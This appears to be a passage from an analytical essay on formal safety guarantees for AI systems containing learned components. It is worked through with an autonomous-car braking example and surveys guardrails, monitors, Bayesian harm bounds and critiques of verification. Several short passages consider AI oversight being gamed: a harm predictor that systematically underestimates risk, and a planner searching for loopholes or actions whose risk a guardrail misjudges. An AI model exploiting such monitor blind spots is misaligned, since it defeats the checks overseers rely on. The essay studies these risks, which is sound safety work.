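Nora Ammann, one of their co-authors, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that only predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. She applies this idea to screening viruses. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check every protein it makes against every protein on the surface of human cells and find that no pair lets it in. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

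For the brake, the cost appears when the car drives past a pavement. Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 metres from the car's path and, in the model, may walk straight into it at any moment at up to s metres per second. She needs t = 3/s seconds to get there. A vehicle with speed v and braking u needs v²/(2u) metres to stop, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains for a robot approaching a wall. At 20 metres per second on a dry road that is 25 metres. (The half-second steps of the earlier example made it 30.)

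Under the last draft of the braking rule, a moving car must stay more than 5 metres from anyone ahead of it. When the car is x metres from the pedestrian, it is safe if it can still stop in time,

x > v²/(2u) + 5,

or if it will be past her before she reaches its path,

x < v · t.

As the car approaches, x goes through every value, so the car can keep its speed only if one condition takes over before the other ends:

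v²/(2u) + 5 < v · t.

| Top speed the model allows the pedestrian | Permitted speeds, dry road (u = 8) | Permitted speeds, wet road (u = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres per second | 2.7 to 29 metres per second | 2.9 to 17 metres per second |
| 2 metres per second | 4 to 20 metres per second | 5 to 10 metres per second |
| 3 metres per second | none | none |

There is a lower limit because a slow car takes too long to get past her. The calculation ignores the car's length and any reaction delay, both of which make matters worse.

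If the pedestrian's assumed top speed is 3 metres per second, as fast as the child ran in an earlier example, the car can't pass her at any speed. It has to stop and wait for her to leave, and on a street where somebody is always standing by the kerb, it can't drive at all. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) used a limit of 2 metres per second in any direction, as in the middle row, for a program that overrides unsafe driving decisions. In simulation the car never violated its specification, though longer sensing delays forced it to brake earlier.

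Over-approximation makes the assumption about the pedestrian's speed easy to find and dispute, because it is a single number. Someone still has to choose 2 instead of 3, and that choice sets how fast a child can run and still be covered by the guarantee.

Caution also changes how people behave. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, describe the "Freezing Robot Problem", in which pedestrians learn that a car always yields and take priority every time, until it makes no progress. They propose that the car pose a credible but very small risk of collision, or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close, and they tested this approach with a real vehicle and human subjects. Setting the size of these risks is again a choice about acceptable harm.

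Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who dismissed the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, also complains that advocates of the approach have closed, well-understood domains in mind when they discuss its feasibility, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Another critic asked Ammann how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann thinks the approach suits problems like managing electrical grids and supply chains, but is less suited to problems where the outcome depends on what individual people do.

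The pedestrian at the kerb is an intermediate case. Nobody can bound her intentions, but physiology limits how fast she can run, so a sound bound on her movement exists. The table shows that this bound may leave the car no room to drive.

The worry is also older than the framework. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, who later co-wrote the framework paper, warned with Sadigh and Sastry that over-approximate models of city traffic would probably produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice, and that it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables.

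Narrower assumptions make the method more practical. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) present a planner that tracks every possible state of a road user hidden behind a truck or bus, and rules out more of these states as the car sees more of the junction. It plans for the likely case that nobody emerges, but always keeps a safe response available in case somebody does. In a simulated junction, it avoided collisions with less caution than a planner that doesn't account for what the car will see later.

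Nyberg and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes that hidden road users obey the traffic rules and that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight. The second assumption sets P(G) to zero, so anyone who installs a real camera network has to add its errors back.

### Requirements for the whole system

Seshia and colleagues also proposed avoiding the need to define "pedestrian" by specifying what the whole vehicle must do and leaving the classifier out of the formula. For example, the formula could require a moving vehicle to keep a minimum distance from any object. Test engineers can then check the requirement by measuring that distance.

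The detector's errors still matter, because the detector still triggers the braking, but they are now faults of the system and don't change what the rule means. If the detector missed children on scooters, the car would violate the rule by getting too close to them. The rule still involves judgment in the words "any object". A car that has to keep its distance from plastic bags will brake sharply for them, and to exempt the bags, the engineers would have to put a classifier back in the rule.

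A requirement of this kind also shows which of the detector's errors are dangerous. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) studied a simulated emergency brake that uses radar within 30 metres and an image classifier beyond that. They analysed the car with a classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. The starting speeds and distances that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second form the "region of uncertainty", where safety depends on the classifier.

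The team then searched that region for pictures the network misclassifies. When the moving car was travelling at 25 miles per hour and was 40 metres from a stationary car, a dim picture with the stationary car in the middle of the road led to a collision. From 45 metres, the moving car stopped in time despite the classifier's error. In a second simulation, a network that detects cows classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified images the search found caused the car to hit the cow.

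For the combined bound, engineers therefore need to count only the errors inside the region of uncertainty. They have to measure the error rate there, since it may be much higher than the overall average. Dreossi and colleagues searched for failures, and say that nobody can expect to prove a system correct if it includes components this opaque.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) aims to prove a car safe in two parts, using a contract, a set of conditions on the network's outputs. One part shows that the car is safe if the outputs meet those conditions, and the other has to show that they do. A reviewer can see from the contract exactly what the proof requires of the network. The second part is harder. The paper's method identifies groups of similar training images on which the network is likely to give stable answers, but this doesn't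 support the contract for images unlike those in the groups.

### Many models instead of one

Engineers who aren't sure which model is right can keep several and weight them by how well each fits the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to bound the probability of harm. Each candidate model, or theory, starts with a prior probability. Its posterior probability given the data is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory assigned to the data.

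Suppose there are three theories about the person at the kerb:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| She has seen the car and will wait | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| She hasn't seen the car | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| She is drunk | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is about 0.026, which would be much too low if she hasn't seen the car. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all more probable ones. With α = 0.05, the second theory qualifies (0.08 is more than 5% of 0.98) and the third doesn't (0.02 is less than 5% of 1), so the bound is 0.2. With α = 0.01, the third also qualifies and the bound rises to 0.5.

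The theorem states that the true chance of harm stays below this bound at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

The true theory therefore has to be on the list, and someone has to know roughly how much prior probability it received. In the experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chose among ten options, any of which could "explode" if its reward was too high. The 1,024 theories had equal priors, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the safety check rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the check rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the check did about as well as the simple weighted average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The theorem offers no guarantee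 for α above about 0.001, so it applies only where the check is very cautious.

The method makes disagreement between models visible, and a reviewer can add a fourth theory and recompute the bound. But she may not notice that a theory is missing, and the priors are judgments that the data correct only slowly. As long as the records are accurate, the data also fit the theory that harm occurred and the theory that someone recorded harm equally well. The same is true of "pedestrian" and "what the annotators marked as a pedestrian". The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include how to limit excessive caution and how to prevent an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimate.

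*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) builds on this line of work by proposing "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. It would block another AI system's action whenever the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In the proposal's most recent theoretical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues ask whether training could produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm.

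The paper's design never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up in any group with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training favours such a pattern.

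This guarantee is relative to what the available data support. If the data contain no case of a child running after a ball, an honest predictor may rate the street as safe, and the theorem still holds. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes from the theorem's scope, along with badly chosen priors and queries designed to mislead the predictor. Engineers who put a planner behind such a guardrail would still have to test whether the planner's search finds actions whose risk the predictor underestimates.

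### Checks while the car is driving

Seshia and colleagues recommend proving safety from assumptions that the system can monitor efficiently as it runs and, preferably, explain to a human operator. Zou (2026) adds in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a vehicle has to notice that visibility has deteriorated and also work out what this means for safe operation.

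The check is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Ammann describes a design in which a complex, unverified controller drives as long as a simple backup could still take over and keep the car safe. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, the backup needs 25 metres to stop plus a 5-metre margin, and the car travels another 10 metres in the next half-second. The complex controller may therefore drive for another half-second if the pedestrian is more than 40 metres away. If she might also walk towards the car at 2 metres per second for the three seconds until it stops, the required distance rises to 46 metres.

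The verifier never has to analyse the complex controller, and the proof covers only a few seconds at a time. But the proof relies on a measured distance, which the car doesn't have if it hasn't detected the pedestrian. It also relies on the same assumptions about grip and walking speed as any other braking proof, although the car can check some of these, for example by estimating grip from wheel slip.

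Such a monitor reduces the corresponding term in the combined bound. If an assumption fails in one approach in a thousand, and the monitor reacts in time in 99% of those cases, the term falls to one in 100,000. To establish the 99% with 95% confidence, engineers would need to observe the monitor catching about 300 failures without a miss, which would take about 300,000 approaches. Engineers can stage the failures instead, but then someone has to judge whether the staged failures resemble real ones.

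Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but goes a little too far in saying it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. The guarantee is conditional, and the monitor detects when a condition no longer holds. Monitors can also fail, so a certificate that depends on one should include its failure rate.

### Replacing a network with readable code

Engineers can also try to replace a network with a short program that behaves almost the same way, which is called distillation. It works best for controllers, whose inputs already have a plain meaning. A network that decides when to brake might follow a rule close to "brake if the distance is less than v²/16 + 8". A reviewer can read that, notice that 16 is twice the car's deceleration on a dry road, and ask whether the rule is still safe in the rain.

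Distilling a camera network is much harder. Dreossi and colleagues approximated two image classifiers on pictures of a car on a desert road. They described each picture by three numbers: the car's position across the road, its distance, and the brightness. They used each classifier's answers on 1,000 pictures to build a simple function of these numbers. Plots of the function showed that one classifier, AlexNet, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, which nobody could have found by reading its weights.

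On 300 other pictures, the function disagreed with AlexNet 9% of the time and with the second classifier, Inception-v3, 17% of the time. If the engineers use the function to prove the car safe but leave the network in the car, they have to add this disagreement to the combined bound. At 9%, it would be ninety times the detector's error in the worked example. They could install the function in the car instead, but it takes three numbers as input, not an image, so another network would have to estimate those numbers from the camera image.

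Dreossi and colleagues chose the three numbers by hand. Anyone who reads the function can see that it does not depend on the other car's colour or the weather, and can ask for a version that does.

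## Whether learned parts undo the explicitness of the guarantee

A reader of the function that Dreossi and colleagues built can see which three numbers it depends on, and therefore what it leaves out. Most learned components come with no such list. A critic could turn this into an argument against any formal guarantee that contains them:

1. A formal guarantee is worth having mainly because other people can find its assumptions and dispute them.
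2. Learned components contain judgments that can decide the verdict.
3. Nobody can read those judgments from the certificate.
4. A guarantee with learned components is therefore explicit only in form.

### Which premises hold

Advocates of the framework largely accept the first premise. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their approach with probabilistic safety assessment in other industries, where a developer must specify every assumption behind a safety claim, and a regulator or the public can challenge it. But a proof has a second benefit, which the argument doesn't affect. The verifier covers every case in the model, including cases no tester would have tried. If a solver finds an image that the stop-sign detector accepts and the steering network ignores, the engineers have learned something, even though nobody can say how the detector works.

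The second premise applies only to learned components whose output the verifier takes as given, such as the pedestrian detector, the model of how pedestrians move and the drafted rule. A decision to label scooter riders as vehicles made a failing car pass, so a detector can decide the verdict. A language model that searches for a proof can't decide the verdict, because a separate program checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues mention proof checkers that are only a few hundred lines long and written by people.

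Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The formula doesn't contain the scooter decision, but a reviewer can find it in the labelling instructions if the company attaches them. The conclusion also needs the extra assumption that reading is the only way to dispute a judgment. A reviewer who can't read a detector can still test it, or replace it and see whether the verdict changes.

Whether that is good enough depends partly on what formal guarantees offered before they had neural networks in them.

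### Judgment in older proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, pointed out that what people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step between the two that no proof covers. They added that checking a program against its specification is worthwhile only if the two have independent origins. In practice, when a program fails, engineers revise it with the specification in mind, or revise the specification with the program in mind, so the two are no longer independent. The same thing happened automatically when the language models copied faulty rules from the code they were meant to check.

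They argued mainly that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by explaining it to each other, using it and finding new proofs of it, whereas nobody would ever read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They wrongly concluded that program verification was bound to fail. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor*, Leslie Lamport credits them with excellent observations but says they set reasonable engineering against a view of verification that only its most naive advocates held, though he admits there were quite a few of those.

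Proof checkers now handle research mathematics, including OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, but five experts still had to decide whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described continues, but it now concerns the statement more than the proof.

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, saw a different gap. Deduction can establish what an algorithm does because an algorithm is a logical structure, but Fetzer thought it could never guarantee the physical causes and effects of a program running on a machine. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, replied that he had misrepresented the field and that it had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. But at least one of the field's founders had held the kind of view Fetzer criticized. The logician Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System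 Correctness*, quotes Tony Hoare as writing that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found by deduction from its text. In an online exchange, Fetzer and Martin (1990) agreed that the dispute was about whether proofs can give a conclusive guarantee of performance or only relative, inconclusive evidence.

Barwise blamed much of the quarrel on the "Fallacy of Identification", the mistake of treating a mathematical model as the thing it models. He thought computers were one of the safer cases, because people build them and understand them well. Some of Fetzer's critics made a similar point about logic gates. A physical gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function it stands for, but the difference is small enough to ignore because manufacturers design the gate to match the function. This reasoning doesn't extend to a label such as "pedestrian", because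 the people it describes weren't designed to match it.

The gap between model and world can be very large even when people wrote every line of the model. In October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a mass of Soviet missiles. The radar signals were reflecting off the rising Moon. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof of the software would probably not have prevented the alarm, because the fault was in the model, whose designers hadn't thought of the Moon.

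Logic deals with the relationship between a program and a model. Smith wrote that there was no theory of the relationship between the model and the world. He wanted his colleagues to drop the word "correctness" and call their results "relative consistency". But he thought proofs were very useful, because trying to construct one typically forces people to spell out their model, and they find many bugs in the process.

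Learned components seem to have an advantage here. A hand-written model can go into service before anyone has measured how well it fits the world. A trained detector nearly always comes with labelled test images, and its error rate on them is a partial measurement of the relationship that Smith found missing. However, the test images would probably have omitted the Moon too, so the error rate would not have covered that case.

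### Numbers supplied by experts

Nuclear engineers have long put expert judgment into formal calculations as numbers. The best-known case is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His team used fault trees, diagrams that show how component failures and operator mistakes combine to cause an accident. They assigned a probability to each failure and calculated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Accidents had been too rare to supply all the probabilities, so many of the inputs were estimates, such as how often operators make mistakes under stress.

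The team also had to decide how strongly the failures of backup components are linked, which is the same problem as a detector's repeated misses. Where it lacked data, it sometimes calculated one probability for independent failures and another for failures that always coincide, and took the square root of their product. For a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians at each of three looks, this method would give

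√(1/8,000 × 1/20) = 1/400.

Anyone can check the arithmetic and see how the figure was calculated, but there is no particular reason to think it is close to the true one.

In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the fault trees but objected to much of the statistics. It couldn't say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

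The committee could make its objections because the study set out its inputs and methods. Some of the most important numbers came from judgment, and the formal calculation left them open to criticism. This supports the view that formal models have always contained judgment, and that a guarantee can contain a great deal of it and still be explicit.

However, a neural network's judgment is harder to examine than an expert's. A reviewer can ask an engineer why she chose a number, and she might say that it came from a similar valve in an oil refinery, which the reviewer can then dispute. A fault tree also has few enough inputs for a committee to work through the important ones. A detector has millions of weights, none of which is an estimate of anything by itself.

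### Knowledge that resists statement

Smith observed that every specification relies on unstated assumptions, some of which nobody could state. A contract for a refrigerator might specify its temperature, volume and power consumption, but it won't include a clause against flinging projectiles out at high speed. Anyone who thought of that clause could add it.

Other knowledge is much harder to put into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side, and a formula gives how sharp the curve has to be at a given speed and tilt. Most cyclists have never heard of the formula, and learning it wouldn't help anyone stay upright.

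The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). People leave the first kind unstated because it is secret or because they don't realise that others lack it. The second kind is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Scientists may be able to describe it, but a learner can't use the description. The third kind belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living there. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which requires a feel for how local drivers and pedestrians make way for each other.

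A pedestrian detector involves all three. The rule that scooter riders count as vehicles is merely unstated, because somebody wrote it down for the annotators and could publish it. The way the network gets from pixels to a score is more like a cyclist's balance. Unlike the cyclist's skill, the network's weights are a complete written record that anyone can copy exactly, but people lack a description of how they work that is short enough to use.

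Worden argues in *AI and World Models* (2026) that no such description of a large network is possible. He compares a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if the program gets 120 test questions right, he thinks we have no reason to trust its next answer, because the only theory of the program is the table itself.

Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, describes a small counterexample. A network had learned to add numbers, and an automatic method turned it into readable Python code. Tegmark's team then used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. It probably helped that addition has a short definition, which "pedestrian" doesn't seem to have.

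Worden is also too pessimistic about testing. If the 120 questions were a random sample of those the program will face, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it will get fewer than about 2.5% of future questions wrong, though nobody can tell from the tests which ones.

Collins's third kind of knowledge raises a problem that neither documents nor tests can permanently solve. When a city allows electric scooters on its pavements, people there soon change their view of what drivers must look out for. The network still reflects the annotators' old view until somebody relabels the images and retrains it.

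The claim that nobody can read a detector's judgments is about right for how the detector turns pixels into a score, but it is wrong for the labelling rules if the company shares them.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the critic of over-approximation, makes a broader complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He isn't hostile to the field; he maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that can also verify Python programs and that he estimates about a million developers use. He objects that a proof relative to a world model moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to convince him that the model matches the real world well enough. At that point he would rather they did threat modelling directly, by asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

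Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives an example of how much a proof can leave out. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof guaranteed that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but it didn't cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

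Dickson is less fair when he writes that advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of zero, because Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept a bound on the probability of failure. Dickson also argues that proving a piece of DNA harmless would require simulating whole human bodies. One reader of the essay objected that this was Dickson's own version of the proposal, and that the original proposal was to check narrower questions. The framework's examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

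Moving a problem is worthwhile if it becomes easier to work on. In the braking example, the formal model replaces the question of whether the car is safe with questions about two equations, a distance, and a detector's miss rate, each of which is easier to check than the whole car. Threat modelling also relies on somebody's picture of the world, and a list of threats can omit cyclists as easily as a formula can.

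But Hatfield-Dodds has a good case when the learned part makes up most of the world model. A trained simulator of an entire street may be about as hard to check as the car itself. The verifier can still search the simulator's predictions more thoroughly than any tester could, but this search gives people no more reason to believe the predictions.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this objection applies to every strategy for safe AI, and that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a requirement, presumably nobody can ensure it another way. They add that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

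That last step proves too little, because the dangerous system's model of the world might exist only in its weights. Accurate models could then be possible while readable ones remained out of reach, which was close to Greenblatt's worry in his exchange with Skalse. People can also rely on things they can't model. De Millo and colleagues mention numerical methods that engineers used to build aircraft and drill oil wells, although nobody knew why the methods worked. Engineers trusted them because of years of use.

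Years of use don't help, though, if the first serious failure would be a catastrophe. Smith made this point about the American missile defence system of the 1980s, which nobody could ever test under the conditions it was meant for. He added that simulations are no substitute, because they test a program against the model, not the world. The reply by Dalrymple and colleagues is strongest in such cases. When there can be no track record, people have to reason from some model, and it is better to have one they can inspect. This argument is convincing for a causal model that experts have audited, but much less so for a black-box simulator, which the framework also admits as a world model, at the bottom of its scale.

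A guarantee can also contain parts that nobody has proved anything about. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that engineers who verify a security system typically assume that its encryption is unbreakable. He writes that every such assumption needs to be addressed somehow, but not necessarily by formal verification. A measured error rate could similarly address an assumption about a detector.

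### One named black box

The case for learned components looks strongest when compared with an alternative that many companies would find easier, which is to train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. That network also determines what counts as a pedestrian, how much distance to leave and how long to wait at a crossing. But nobody can locate these decisions in the network, or change one and be sure that the others stay the same.

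If the detector is a separate component, a reviewer knows where the decision about pedestrians is made. She can measure how often the detector is wrong and replace it with another. The distance becomes a number in a formula. The judgment is then confined to one black box with an error bound, instead of being spread through the whole system.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to expect that the world model will often be simpler than the policy. Like Skalse, they mention the rules of chess, and they add that writing down the axioms of geometry is much easier than writing a program that is good at proving theorems from them. They regard it as an empirical question whether the world model or the policy is easier to make readable in a given domain.

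In driving, the policy might be simpler than the model. A careful driver slows down outside a school without predicting what any particular child will do, and a model that predicted the children would be far more complicated than her policy of driving slowly. Chess and geometry are also unusual because people invented their rules, so a short, exact description of them exists.

Naming a separate component also doesn't determine what it responds to. If an extractor learned only from braking decisions, its "pedestrian" output can actually track red lights. An error bound can also fail if the planner selects for conditions in which the detector fails. The argument for a named black box is therefore good if the engineers labelled the concept directly and measured the errors on the finished system. If they did neither, the judgment is still hidden, even though the component's name is reassuring.

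### A model that includes people

All of this gets harder as a guarantee covers more of what people do. Worden argues that a world model meant to keep AI safe has to include the human social world, because unforeseen consequences of an AI system's actions affect that world as much as the physical one. For example, the safety of a self-driving taxi depends partly on whether somebody can sabotage it.

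Worden's concern is that social theories are much weaker than physical ones. A good physical theory has fairly clear limits, explains a lot of data with a few assumptions, and usually makes predictions. Theories of how people behave tend to have fuzzy limits and few systematic comparisons with data, and would probably imply that people are unpredictable anyway. To judge whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous, a world model would need to predict how the user will interpret it, and Worden points out that people are very unreliable at this.

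Dickson raises a similar problem about the specification. A rule against misinformation needs a definition of misinformation, and a genuine photograph can be misleading in the wrong context. Somebody has to decide whether such a photograph counts as misinformation, because no amount of data about the physical world would settle it.

Worden also holds that the world model must be ordinary software and not a neural network, because otherwise nobody could prove anything useful about it. But if there are no compact theories of social life to write down, the obvious way to predict people is to train a network on records of what they do, which he rules out. He suggests keeping a wide range of theories with broad probabilities, and accepts that the resulting guardrail may block more actions.

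Dalrymple and colleagues also have doubts about an accurate, readable model of human behaviour, which they say would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose giving the verifier a set of ways each person might behave and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. Both proposals keep the judgments about people where a reviewer can read them, but they make the system more cautious, and for a car beside a busy pavement this sometimes meant not being able to drive at all.

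### What the word "proved" covers

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds his program to an automatic verifier and gets back the message "VERIFIED". He then knows that the program is formally correct, but not how dependable it is, within what limits it will work, or what happens outside them. They worried that such a message would encourage people to remove safeguards, and saw a sign of this in the notes on the programming language Euclid, whose designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

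A company can word a result in many ways. The detector in the car from the first example finds a pedestrian nine times in ten at each look. All of these statements except the first follow from the same calculation, and the first is the most likely to appear in an advertisement.

| Published statement | What a reader can dispute |
|---|---|
| The car is proved safe around pedestrians. | Nothing in particular |
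| In a model of a dry road, the car stays more than 5 metres from a pedestrian with probability 0.999. | The distance and the road surface |
| The same, if the detector finds nine pedestrians in ten at each look and its misses are independent. | Also the detection rate and the independence of misses |
| The same, where "pedestrian" means anyone the annotators marked under the attached instructions. | Also the decision about people on scooters |

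The fourth statement is still a theorem about a car with a neural network in it, but the detector now appears among the conditions, so a reader can see that the proof depends on it. Three extra lines of text would answer much of the objection that learned parts bring in judgment unnoticed, although a company might not welcome the questions that follow.

Even an explicit error bound doesn't show which people a detector misses. If it misses one person in a thousand, all of those missed could be wheelchair users. A reader would need separate error rates to find that out, and someone would first have to think of measuring wheelchair users as a group.

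Even the most honest certificate would omit some judgments, because nobody knows about them. Mootz and colleagues could have published every choice they made in training their world model, and the list would not have included the missing block, which they found only through their paired scenes. For such omissions, a certificate can at most include a record of which differences the engineers tested, so that a reviewer can suggest one they missed.
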